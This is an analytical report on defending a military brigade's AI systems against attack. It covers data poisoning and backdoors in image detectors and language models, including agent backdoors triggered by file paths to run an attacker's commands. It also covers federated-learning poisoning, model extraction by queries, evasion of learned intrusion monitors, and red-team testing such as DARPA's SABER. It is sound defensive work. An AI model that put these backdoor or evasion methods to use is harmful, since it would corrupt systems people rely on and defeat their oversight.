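Believability checks can help people decide which reports to examine, but they can also flag too many. With 1,000 tracks reporting every 10 seconds, the 9.21 threshold would reject about 60 true reports a minute. If the software alerts an officer only after three rejections in a row on the same track, chance alone would cause about one false alert every three hours. The actual rate would be higher, because a vehicle that brakes or turns sharply may fail several checks in a row.

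If the 20-person targeting cell described earlier makes a thousand decisions an hour, it has 72 seconds of one person's time for each. Suppose the checks flag 5% of the decisions, and one person spends 10 minutes on each flagged one. Those 50 decisions would occupy more than eight people for the whole hour, leaving about 44 seconds for each of the other 950. That may be worthwhile if the flags are usually right, but if most are false alarms, the cell would do better to make fewer decisions an hour.

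What the operator sees also matters. The Plymouth system shows its adjusted confidence to a remote operator and does not block suspicious contacts. The experiments measured those scores but not whether operators acted on them, and Walter and colleagues say they did not try to find the right amount of information to display. A short reason, such as "no radar contact here", would probably be more useful than a confidence of 0.54, because the operator would know what to check next.

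To find vehicles that the detector misses, someone has to watch the video without the boxes the detector draws. A person who watches a random six minutes of each hour has about a 10% chance of seeing any one tank that passes briefly through the picture. If 20 tanks pass at different times, the chance of seeing at least one is about 88%. This can reveal that the detector has stopped finding tanks, though it won't find every tank the detector missed.

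## Protecting training data, model updates and query access

If the detector stops finding tanks, one possible cause is that an enemy corrupted its training pictures months before the brigade installed it.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Data poisoning can make a model worse overall, but testers will probably notice a detector that does badly on everything. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input and then gives the output the attacker chose.

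Suppose a vendor has 10,000 pictures of tanks and trucks, and an attacker adds 100 pictures of tanks with an orange panel on the turret, all labelled "truck". During training, the model adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. It learns from thousands of other pictures that a tank's shape means "tank", so it can match the 100 false labels only by giving weight to the panel. No other picture has an orange panel, so nothing in the data corrects this. If enemy crews later fit orange panels to their tanks, the detector will call them trucks. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes other backdoors that make a detector miss marked objects or report objects that don't exist.

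A reviewer could spot those wrong labels, but an attacker can also poison a model with correctly labeled images. If the panel appears on many real trucks, the model may learn to treat it as a sign of a truck, and the attacker can then put the panel on a tank to disguise it as a truck.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a simplified model to explain why a few poisoned examples can be enough to backdoor a neural network. If an attacker uses a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in a model with fixed features, but only about 3 times stronger in one that learns its own features, as modern networks do. The effect on accuracy for clean inputs shrinks with the square of the poisoned share, so a tenth of the poison has about a hundredth of the effect. Experiments on small images supported the analysis.

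### The 250-document study and its successor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

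The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 such documents.

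The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task. Poisoning at this stage is probably the greater danger for the brigade's planner, because the Army would fine-tune it on military reports, some of which an enemy can influence.

Gibberish is easy to notice and less dangerous than a plausible but wrong plan. In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

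A follow-up a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found a more durable backdoor. The researchers trained three models on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. An ordinary file path containing a certain company's name triggered the backdoor, which made the agent run an attacker's command.

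| Model size (parameters) | Test requests on which the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

These results required poisoning 0.1% of the text, about 240 times as many tokens as the 250 documents contained. The backdoor still sometimes worked on the largest model when 0.0005% of the text was poisoned, which is close to the earlier study's total number of poisoned tokens.

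The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one scored 58.3%, so ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The trigger is also worrying because it came from the user's own request. If the brigade's planner had a similar backdoor, the name of a river or unit in a request might activate it without the enemy sending anything into the network.

### Detectors seem harder to poison

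Image detectors have generally needed a much larger share of poisoned data. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks at TNO, the Dutch organisation behind the video perturbation tests. They added a colourful patch to some of the training pictures, labelled the objects in them as trucks, and trained two common detectors on the data. The table shows results for the newer detector, YOLOv10, across nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines missed and false detections, and 100 is perfect.

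| Training pictures poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9 |
| 20% | 5% to 10% | 88 to 92 |
| 30% | 17% to 39% | 80 to 86 |
| 40% | 37% to 50% | 65 to 77 |

To poison 40% of a vendor's pictures, an attacker would need control of much of the data set, and testers would notice the loss of accuracy. The patch may not have caused all of the recorded successes, because the poisoned detectors often mislabelled clean pictures as trucks at a similar rate. But the data set was small, and the team had not tuned the stock patch to the detector.

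A better trigger may need far fewer examples. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) used a substitute detector to design a cluster of 250 points as a trigger for lidar-based detectors. They added the cluster to cars in the training data, poisoning only 0.5% of it and leaving every label correct. One detector then mistook pedestrians and cyclists carrying the cluster for cars 73% of the time. In their scenario, the attacker only has to place an object where data-collection vehicles will record it. However, they added the points by computer and have not yet shown that a physical object would work.

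Results for models that answer questions about pictures also vary. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three kinds of trigger worked almost every time when half the data was poisoned and never worked when 0.1% was. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), triggers that were weak at 1% poisoning became reliable at about 5%. A program office therefore can't treat 250 poisoned pictures as a danger threshold for the brigade's detector, or assume that an attacker would need thousands.

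### Four ways in, and why a firewall passes them

**Public data sets** are often just lists of web addresses where the pictures are stored. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by NSA, CISA and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, warns that an attacker can buy an expired web domain and replace the pictures on it. Buying enough domains to poison a data set often costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes copies of its text at known times, so an attacker who edits pages just before a copy is made could poison up to 6.5% of that copy.

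Labelling contractors handle thousands of pictures, and one dishonest employee could mislabel some. The vendor can have a second firm relabel a random 5%. If 100 pictures are mislabelled, this sample has a 99.4% chance of including at least one, but a single wrong label may look like an honest mistake.

Battlefield recordings may be the easiest training data to poison, because an enemy decides what its own vehicles look like. It could drive trucks with orange panels past a brigade's drones for six months, wait for the Army to retrain the detector on the video, and then fit the panels to tanks so that the detector might mistake them for trucks.

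Vendors also start from ready-made models. Liezenga and colleagues note that building a military detector without such models or public data is extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible. If the ready-made model has a backdoor, the vendor's further training on clean data may not remove it.

A firewall would let all four through because the files come from a permitted supplier in the right format, with valid signatures. In the truck example, every picture is also genuine and correctly labelled. The danger comes from a pattern across many files, but a firewall checks each file separately. When the trigger appears in battle, it arrives as normal drone video.

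### What segmentation adds

Segmentation can't identify a poisoned picture, but it can limit who is able to add one and how quickly it reaches a working model.

A separate training environment keeps an intruder in the brigade's data layer away from the stored training images. The training machines also need access to outside data, while the brigade's live models don't. Separation is difficult if soldiers fine-tune models in the field, as the Army wants, because the same servers may then hold both live tracks and training data. The brigade would need at least separate accounts and storage for the two.

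A data diode can carry updates one way from the program office to the brigade, and the brigade's recordings can leave over a separate one-way link. If the model in an update is backdoored, the diode will still deliver it. To confirm that a file arrived intact, the brigade's engineers could phone the program office and read out the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the file does.

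The third measure is to quarantine new data before anyone trains on them. NSA advises checking data before they enter the store, signing them on arrival, and recording each later change as a new entry. If the store fails its integrity check before a training run, engineers should stop the run and audit the data.

Waiting also gives staff time to find and correct wrong labels. If troops capture a village two weeks after a drone filmed it, for example, they may find that the "tanks" in the footage were inflatable. But a two-week wait also means that the detector takes two weeks longer to learn to recognise a new enemy vehicle.

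Software can screen the data during the wait. TNO's AutoDetect compresses and rebuilds each picture, then flags any with an area it rebuilds badly. On the military pictures, a poisoned picture had a 94% chance of scoring as more suspicious than a clean one. However, the test used a colourful patch, and a plain panel on a truck would probably stand out less.

NSA's advice to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples now looks weaker. Five months after the guide appeared, Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents could remain effective despite a more than twentyfold increase in clean text. Clean data can still help when the model trains on it after the poisoned data, as in the English-to-German test, but the program office shouldn't rely on it.

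### Accepting a model update

The program office can do most of the checks once, on behalf of all the brigades that use the detector. Each brigade then repeats the first check and does the last two steps.

1. **Check the signature and the version.** Engineers reject a file if its signature fails. An old version also has a valid signature, so they need a list of approved versions to stop an attacker from reinstalling one with a known flaw.
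2. **Open the file on an isolated machine.** Some model formats can carry code that runs when a computer loads the file. A format that stores only numbers avoids this.
3. **Compare the record of data sources with the last one.** The supplier lists the data sets, labelling firms and ready-made models it used. NSA also recommends asking for a formal certification that they contain no known compromised data, though this doesn't cover poison that nobody has found.
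4. **Test the model on data held back from the supplier.** If the old detector finds 950 of 1,000 tanks and the new one finds 940, the difference could easily be chance. A fall to 800 could not. The pictures should include the markings and equipment that enemy vehicles currently carry, since any of them could be a trigger.
5. **Run the old and new versions side by side.** For a few days, both process the live video, but only the old version's results go to the fusion model. Staff look into the cases where the two disagree.
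6. **Install the new version and keep the old one ready.** The brigade saves the old model with its settings and practises switching back.

The fourth step would catch damage like that in TNO's 40% test, but would probably miss a backdoor like Hu's, which left ordinary scores unchanged. The data record is more useful if somebody discovers the poison later. Suppose an investigator finds that the vendor trained the April, June and September versions on a poisoned batch of pictures from March. Switching from September back to June would not help. The brigade would have to return to the February version, which can't recognise any vehicle the enemy has introduced since. The brigade therefore needs to keep several old versions, and the record has to show which data went into each.

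### What US law requires of the Pentagon and its suppliers

Section 1512 of the U.S. defence act for fiscal 2026 gives some of these checks a legal basis. It requires an AI security policy that covers supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", which use the kind of hidden code that the second step guards against. Congress also told the Pentagon to review its AI security practices and to submit a report by 31 August 2026 that covered unauthorised AI software and models from foreign countries of concern.

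U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the framework for contractors to cover data poisoning, tampering and theft. The framework applies to a model's parameters, its training data and the software that evaluates whether the model is trustworthy. Its strictest rules, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that given to national security systems.

Contractors won't have to follow the framework until the Pentagon puts it into its procurement rules. Congress wants the framework to build on existing programmes where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' security. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended that programme's second phase, due to begin in November. A programme office that wants data records and held-back tests soon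 would do better to write them into its own contracts.

### Federated learning

The Army could also improve a detector without collecting every unit's video in one place. In federated learning, each unit trains a copy of the model on its own video and sends only the changes in the parameters to a central server. The server combines the changes and returns the new model. NSA's guide lists federated learning as a way to protect privacy, and the method would also keep secret video inside the unit. But nobody at the centre could inspect the video for poisoned data.

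The simplest server averages the changes. Suppose that, for one parameter, nine of ten companies each send a change of +0.10, and an intruder in the tenth sends −2.00. The average is (0.90 − 2.00) / 10 = −0.11, so a single company has reversed the direction of learning. If the server uses the median instead, the result is still +0.10. Another rule, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. A third, called Krum, picks the update closest to its neighbours.

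*Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) tested a case in which one participant trained on wrong labels. Plain averaging did worse under this attack, while most of the other rules for combining model updates withstood it. Without an attack, the less protected rules were more accurate.

An attacker can also keep malicious updates close to the honest ones. *FedGuard* (2025) lists attacks that make only small changes to the parameters, or shrink them, to get past these rules. The rules can also discard useful updates. If only one company has met a new type of enemy tank, its update will differ from the other nine, and the median may ignore the information the Army most needs.

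A server with its own trusted pictures can test each update before using it. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind that needs only an honest server and one honest participant. On small pictures, it did significantly better than the mean, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. The tested attacks were wrong labels, reversed updates and random noise, all of which make a model visibly worse. A backdoored update could score well on the trusted pictures because none of them contains the trigger. The combined model should therefore go through the same acceptance steps as a vendor's update, and the server should keep each unit's contribution so that engineers can rebuild the model without a bad one.

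### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction takes few queries if the model is simple. A linear model with 12 inputs has 12 weights and one constant, so 13 well-chosen queries with exact numerical outputs give an attacker 13 equations, enough to solve for all 13 values.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models hosted on commercial services by querying them. Copying a handwritten-digit recognition model hosted by Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. A second model, trained on census data, took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. A limit of 100 queries a day would have stretched these attacks to about 7 and 15 days, giving a defender time to notice them, provided somebody checked the logs.

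The brigade's detector has far too many parameters for this method, so an attacker would collect its answers and train a substitute on them. Suppose that takes 50,000 labelled pictures. If each login is limited to 100 queries a day, the attacker would need 500 days with one stolen login but 50 days with ten. The brigade should count queries across all accounts as well as for each one. A fixed limit could lock out an officer on the busiest day of a battle, so it may be better to slow the account down and alert an engineer.

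Query limits do not stop an intruder who reads results from the data layer. With a login that can read both the drone video and the detector's labels, an intruder can collect 30 labelled frames a second, or 50,000 in 28 minutes, without sending a query. Many of those frames are nearly identical, so they are less useful than 50,000 different pictures. Few accounts need both feeds in full, so the brigade can restrict who gets both. It can also send exact confidence values only to the fusion model and rounded ones to other users, which makes each result less useful for copying the detector.

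Language models have the same problem, because an attacker can train a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that members of both US parties proposed a bill in October 2026 under which NIST would develop guidance against such attacks.

The protection these limits give depends on what the enemy could find out without them. In RAND's knowledge experiment, an attacker with no access to the target still did most of the damage, so hiding the detector's outputs may help the brigade fairly little. If the detector runs on board a drone, an enemy who shoots it down may recover the whole model without querying it. Encrypting the stored file helps only if the key is not on the drone in readable form.

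An attacker may need very few queries to find the fusion model's settings, even though they are harder to guess from outside. Suppose an intruder at the partner's headquarters wants to know the largest position error the model accepts, and can tell from the tracks the brigade sends back whether the model used a report. If the maximum accepted error is between 0 and 2 km, each test can halve the remaining range, so eight tests narrow it to less than 10 metres. Random errors would make more tests necessary, but still too few to reach any practical daily query limit. The brigade would do better to delay the returned tracks or round their positions, and to investigate a partner whose reports repeatedly fall close to the maximum accepted error.

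## Monitoring the system, isolating faults and testing the defences

An engineer will investigate a partner's suspicious reports only after something draws attention to them. Firewalls, keys and believability checks mostly screen messages as they arrive, so the brigade also needs to monitor its traffic and models over hours and days. When something looks wrong, the brigade has to decide what to disconnect and how to keep fighting without it.

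### What to watch

An intrusion detection system raises an alert when network traffic looks like an attack. The simplest kind compares traffic with descriptions of known attacks or forbidden behaviour. Segmentation makes this easier. If tablets may connect only to the gateway, a single attempt by a tablet to reach the radar justifies an alert, because no soldier's normal work involves such an attempt. On an unsegmented network, the same attempt would look like ordinary traffic.

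A false track from a permitted sender also looks like ordinary traffic, so the brigade has to monitor the models' inputs and outputs too, and check how often its feeds conflict.

| What to watch | A change worth investigating | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | A tablet sends 100 reports an hour instead of 10 | Its company is in a heavy fight |
| Input statistics | The radar's average stated error falls from 100 metres to 30 | Engineers have recalibrated it |
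| Model outputs | The detector finds 15 vehicles an hour instead of 40 | There is fog, or the enemy has stopped moving |
| Disagreement between feeds | The drone fails to confirm 20% of radar tracks instead of 5% | Vehicles have moved under trees |

Some of these changes are too large to be chance. If vehicles appear independently at an average of 40 an hour, the hourly count typically varies by about six, so a count of 15 is below average by roughly four times the usual variation. The real variation is larger because vehicles often travel in columns. Comparing the count with the radar's would show whether the enemy had stopped moving. Somebody would have to watch the video to distinguish fog from an attack on the video, because either could leave the radar's count unchanged.

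A single trust score for each partner can also hide a rare false report. A partner that sends 100 true tracks and one false one is right 99% of the time, so its score would barely change. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) presents a trust estimator for machines that share sensor detections. The estimator separated attacks from normal reports better than a rival method, MATE, in every type of attack tested. The improvement was especially large when the attacker added false objects to finished detections, the case closest to a false track from the brigade's partner. The brigade should therefore score individual tracks as well as the partners that send them.

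### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Suppose ten of every million messages are malicious. A monitor catches 99% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any one alarm is real is:

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

With 1,000 tracks reporting every 10 seconds, the brigade receives a million messages in less than three hours. If those messages trigger about 1,000 alarms, checking every alarm at five minutes each would take about 84 hours of work. Keeping up would require about 30 engineers working without a break.

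If 10 in every million messages are malicious, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds only one true alarm per 10 million messages. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would reduce false alarms from about 1,000 per million messages to about 10, so about half of all alarms would be real. A brigade choosing between two products should compare their false-alarm rates first, and measure them on its own traffic.

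It can also require two monitors to agree. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, a million messages produce about one false alarm and 9.8 true ones. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a poor radio link could set off both monitors. If a tenth of the first monitor's false alarms also set off the second, 100 false alarms remain. Requiring agreement also helps the attacker, who has to evade only one of the two monitors.

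Counting alarms by track may work better. In the time it takes to receive a million messages, each track has 1,000 messages and one false alarm on average. If all ten malicious messages concern the same tank, its track will have about 11 alarms. An alert that requires eight alarms on one track would catch this attack almost every time, and chance alone would trigger it only about once every 12 days. But the alert would miss an attacker who spreads the ten messages over ten tracks, and a faulty sensor can produce many false alarms on one track.

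### Detectors that learn from network traffic

Descriptions of known attacks don't cover new ones, so some intrusion detection systems use machine learning. The software reduces each connection to measurements, called features, such as its length, number of packets and average packet size. A model trained on past connections then estimates how closely a new one resembles an attack, or how far it departs from normal traffic.

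A brigade may have recordings of normal traffic only from exercises. When a battle starts, the traffic on most links will change at once, and a model trained on those recordings may flag much of it. If an intruder was already active during the recording, the model may also learn to treat the intruder's traffic as normal.

An attacker can evade these models by altering their input, as with an image detector. In an experiment, researchers can alter the features directly, but they may produce a combination that no real connection could have. For example, they might reduce the average packet size to 30 bytes, although the headers of an ordinary TCP packet take up at least 40. A real attacker can change the features only through the packets they send, such as by padding them, adding harmless ones or waiting longer between them, and the altered traffic must still carry out the attack. For example,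 an intruder copying 500 megabytes of plans can spread the transfer over two days, but still has to send the plans.

A 2023 survey by Wang and colleagues describes experiments with very different success rates. In one study, attack methods developed for pictures, where an attacker can change any pixel, succeeded 63% to 100% of the time against models trained on three public network data sets. Wang and colleagues don't say whether anyone could have sent packets that produced the altered values. The evasion rate of up to 35.7% mentioned earlier comes from another study, in which researchers altered the network traffic itself. The two studies used different models and data, so the difference doesn't measure how much the limits of real traffic help a defender, but it is a good reason to ask vendors which kind of attack they tested.

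Even at a 35.7% success rate, an attacker who made three independent attempts would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. The failed attempts would raise alarms, but an engineer might not reach them among a thousand false ones. The brigade should therefore keep its fixed alerts, such as the one for a tablet that tries to reach the radar, even if it buys a learned detector. An attacker can't avoid that alert by changing packet sizes or timing.

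### The application that NGC2 quarantined

Software can act on serious alarms, as it has already done in NGC2. Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division told Axios that during testing in 2026, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators determined whether an attacker had compromised it. This is a clear improvement on the early prototype, which, according to the 2025 memo, didn't log what users did.

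The public account is too short to show how well the quarantine worked. It doesn't identify the application, describe its behaviour or say what the investigators concluded. If the application was harmless, this was a false alarm, and the harm it did would depend on how long the application was out of service and what soldiers couldn't do without it, neither of which Axios reports. One quarantine also isn't enough to calculate a detection rate, because nobody outside the Army knows how many suspicious applications the tools missed. Army Cyber Command has run cyber defence assessments alongside NGC2's testing over the past year and may have measured this, but the article contains no results from them.

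Automatic quarantine makes sense if leaving an attacker connected is expected to do more harm than cutting off a sound application. When only 1% of alarms are real, an attack would have to do about 100 times as much harm as a needless quarantine to justify automatic quarantine. The alert that requires eight alarms on one track is a better trigger. If an attack of that kind happens once a month, this alert would produce about 2.6 false alerts for each real one, so an attack would need to do only about 2.6 times as much harm.

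That ratio differs between applications. The brigade could let software quarantine the fuel planner automatically, but require an officer's approval before cutting off the radar. Otherwise, an enemy who learned what triggers the quarantine could imitate an attack to make the software cut off the radar.

Isolation can also be partial. Revoking an application's write permission would stop it from corrupting the map, while soldiers could still use it to read the map. If investigators suspect that the application is leaking data, they also have to cut its network connection.

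Quarantining an application does not correct the records it has already written. If the application corrected two tracks a minute and the tools took three hours to detect the problem, the data layer would contain 360 suspect records. The fusion model would have used some of them, and the planner would have used the fusion model's results. The data layer should therefore label every record with the application that wrote it and the earlier records it came from. Engineers could then mark everything that depended on the 360 suspect records.

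### Working without a suspect feed or model

The brigade needs a fallback for each feed and model before it can afford to isolate any of them.

| What the brigade stops using | How it carries on | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's tracks | A liaison officer reports important vehicles by voice | Most of the partner's tracks, and several minutes on the rest |
| Radar tracks | Drones and soldiers search the most important roads | Coverage at night and in bad weather |
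| Detector | People watch the video without labels | Speed, and most of the video |
| Fusion model | The map shows each feed's tracks separately | A clear count, since one tank may appear three times |
| Planner | Staff write the options themselves | Time |

These fallbacks reduce how much the headquarters can do. Suppose the 20-person targeting cell normally makes a thousand decisions an hour with the detector. Without it, each decision takes one person 10 minutes, so the cell can make only 120 an hour. Commanders should decide in advance which targets come first, because they won't have time to do so during an attack.

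The whiteboard maps at Fort Irwin were backups for soldiers still learning to use their tablets, and Axios doesn't link them to the quarantine or to any attack. But such backups are also useful for security, because a whiteboard or paper map works without power or a network and nobody can alter it remotely.

A whiteboard map goes out of date quickly. If a soldier updates it every 30 minutes, a vehicle moving at 20 km/h can be 10 km from its mark. A whiteboard copied from the digital map will include any false tracks that were on it, so soldiers should write down the time and original source of each mark. They also need to practise working from the whiteboard. An exercise director could switch off the fusion model without warning for two hours and count how many fire missions the brigade still completes correctly.

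Returning a feed to service too early could let the attacker back in. Engineers should first find out how the attacker got in, close that route and replace any keys the attacker could have used. Then they can run the feed in parallel, as they would a new model version, keeping its tracks out of the fusion model while they compare them with another sensor's. The tracker must also restart from new measurements, because a slow drift may have corrupted its estimate.

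A trial period with no false messages is only limited evidence that the attacker has gone. If 300 checked messages are all true, the share of false ones is probably below 1%, but an attacker who suspects a trial can wait until it ends. The brigade could first restore the feed for display only. A day later, it could let the feed's tracks support a strike if another sensor detects the same targets. Engineers can recommend when to take each step, but the commander should decide, because waiting also carries risks in battle.

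### What the Pentagon's test office found

Testing is needed to show whether any of these measures works against a capable enemy. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic tests of major military systems and reports to Congress. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated 12 systems for survivability and found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. Vulnerability to cyberattack was the main reason for the shortfalls.

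Half is better than the 30% of systems that DOT&E judged survivable over the previous nine years. But DOT&E assesses different systems each year, and even if the true rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 would pass about one time in eight. DOT&E also called 10 of 26 test programmes inadequate or only partly adequate, and one limitation it lists is that cyber testers were not allowed to test some networks and subsystems.

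The closest large counterpart to the brigade's system is the US missile defence system, whose sensors and interceptors share data through a battle management system called C2BMC. According to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of the same report, nobody has rigorously tested the missile defence system's extensive cyber-attack surface as a whole in realistic settings. The Missile Defense Agency tested individual parts in fiscal 2025, including C2BMC, a long-range radar (October 2024) and a transportable radar (July 2025). In these tests, a team first worked with the defenders to find weaknesses, then attacked as an enemy would. The public chapter doesn't include the results or whether the attackers sent C2BMC false tracks.

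The system-wide test has not happened partly because other tests ran late, parts of the system were unavailable, and the agency decided that some parts could not be tested as configured. DOT&E recommends regular tests that combine several parts with the soldiers who operate them, and wants cyber testing finished before units receive new versions. An army brigade could have the same scheduling problems with far fewer components.

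Simulations can cause delays too. The Army's integrated air defence system connects radars and launchers through a shared network. Problems with the simulated threats delayed DOT&E's judgement of the system's effectiveness until at least early 2026.

Computers and other devices on military networks use certificates to prove their identity. DOT&E had judged the system that issues these certificates not survivable against moderately capable attackers. The programme office fixed every problem except one, but ran no further operational cyber tests of that part before the system's full deployment in April 2025. The fixes may well work, but a brigade that relies on such certificates to authenticate its radar has no test result to confirm it.

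Trained defenders can affect whether a system survives a cyber attack. In *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)*, from fiscal 2024, DOT&E judged the Army's command-post software survivable when trained cyber defence soldiers used it with integrated defence tools. A unit without those soldiers can't assume it would do as well.

DOT&E had too little data to evaluate whether the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a set of systems for US cyber forces, could keep working under cyberattack. Its annual report also says the Pentagon needs more cyber test teams, with more expertise in AI-based attack and defence.

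### DARPA's SABER programme

DOT&E's survivability ratings don't show how often an enemy could make a model give a wrong output in the field. DARPA's SABER project, announced in March 2025, is meant to help find out. It is forming a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military AI in field exercises. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected sensors, data pipelines and links.

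The plan in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) marks eight points where a red team could attack. The red team could change the scene so that cameras record misleading training data, manipulate a sensor, corrupt the sensor's feed, or alter stored data. It could also tamper with the model, disrupt its live input, query it to copy it, or place a trigger or pattern in the field. The invented brigade has most of these weak points too.

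The red team will attack a self-driving ground vehicle in one nine-month exercise and a drone in another. For the vehicle, the main measure is average speed, and for the drone it is whether the mission succeeds. Bastian combines the damage with the attack's time and cost in one score:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, expressed on a common scale, and the three θ weights add up to one. If the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and slows to 8 km/h under attack, P is 0.4. With T at 0.5, C at 0.3 and equal weights, R is 2.5. R rises when an attack is more damaging, faster or cheaper to produce. The goal is for R in the fourth experiment of each exercise to be 40% higher than in the first.

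Bastian's slides give the drone's failure rate as its measure under attack. If the red team put that rate directly into the formula, an attack that caused more failures would raise P and lower R. DARPA would have to resolve this oddity. A cheap attack that does little damage could also get the same score as an expensive one that stops the vehicle, so a commander would want to see all three numbers.

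According to DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. DARPA also intends to test poisoned data pipelines. The red team will have to deal with several sensors at once and will experiment with how hard its attacks are to detect. It may use network intrusions and radio interference to reach an AI component.

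SABER leaves out several things the brigade needs. It excludes cyberattacks on command-and-control nodes and also language models, so it won't cover the planner. It doesn't aim to develop defences either, although the red team will share what it learns with the defenders. Its results should be most useful for the brigade's detector and drones.

DARPA had published no results by early December 2026. The work is still under way, much of it is secret, and researchers need the agency's approval to publish. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks for the project, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. If the 24-month schedule began in February, the drone exercise would run until late 2027. DARPA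 still says on its *SABER* page that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

### Testing the brigade's whole chain

The brigade can't wait for those results, but it can use the same approach. It can test the whole chain, from attacks on real inputs to what the brigade does as a result. The Pentagon's AI cybersecurity guide divides responsibility for security controls and model performance, and this kind of test covers both together.

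The red team should attack the data as well as the network. One group might start with a captured tablet and see how far it gets. Another might start with control of the partner's feed and send false tracks without breaking any network rule. Others could set out decoys, alter the drone's video or put instructions in text reports. The testers should know how the defences work, because a real enemy may find out. They should report any network they are not allowed to touch as untested.

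Suppose the brigade runs the same exercise several times, with 20 artillery missions in each version, and gets these invented results.

| Attack | Effect on the model's usual score | Missions that hit the right target |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18 of 20 |
| Pattern added to drone video | Detector's average precision falls by 60 points | 17 of 20 |
| Slow drift in ten radar tracks | Average position error rises from 100 to 104 metres | 11 of 20 |
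| Delay on the radar's link | None | 14 of 20 |

The video attack hardly mattered in this exercise, because officers still had radar tracks and watched the video themselves, but it would look like the worst attack if the team judged by model scores alone. The drift barely changed the average error over 1,000 tracks, but the attacker had chosen tracks that the artillery was about to use. The team should also record how long each attack went unnoticed, whether the staff isolated the right component, and how long the brigade took to recover. Some runs should contain no attack, and the operators shouldn't know which, so that the team can count false alarms and needless quarantines.

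Twenty missions of each kind are too few for some questions. Even if the delay had no effect, chance would produce a gap of at least 18 successes to 14 in that direction about 12% of the time. Reliably telling a 90% success rate from a 70% one takes about 60 missions of each kind. Few brigades can run that many live, so most of the missions would have to use recorded data or a simulation, with fewer live ones to check that the simulation gives similar results.

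Early testing also helps, because faults are cheaper to fix before soldiers receive the system. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, guidance from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, says the Pentagon requires cyber testing during the development of all its systems, including prototypes.

A pass applies only to the version the team tested. If each of 40 applications gets one update a month, the brigade's software changes more than once a day, and no red team can run a full exercise that often. *White paper* (2026), which discusses how defence can use civilian research, argues for continuous testing instead of a single check in normal conditions. It describes search-based testing, in which software searches for conditions that make a system fail. The methods are fairly mature, but applying them to jamming, spoofing and the loss of sensors is still future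 work.

The brigade could combine quick tests with slower ones. After every update, software would replay a day of recorded traffic and a library of past attacks through the whole chain, then compare the resulting map and fire missions with the previous version's. Replaying the day of traffic at ten times normal speed takes 2.4 hours. The test has to include every model even if only one has changed, because a small change in a detector's confidence values may change what the fusion model accepts.

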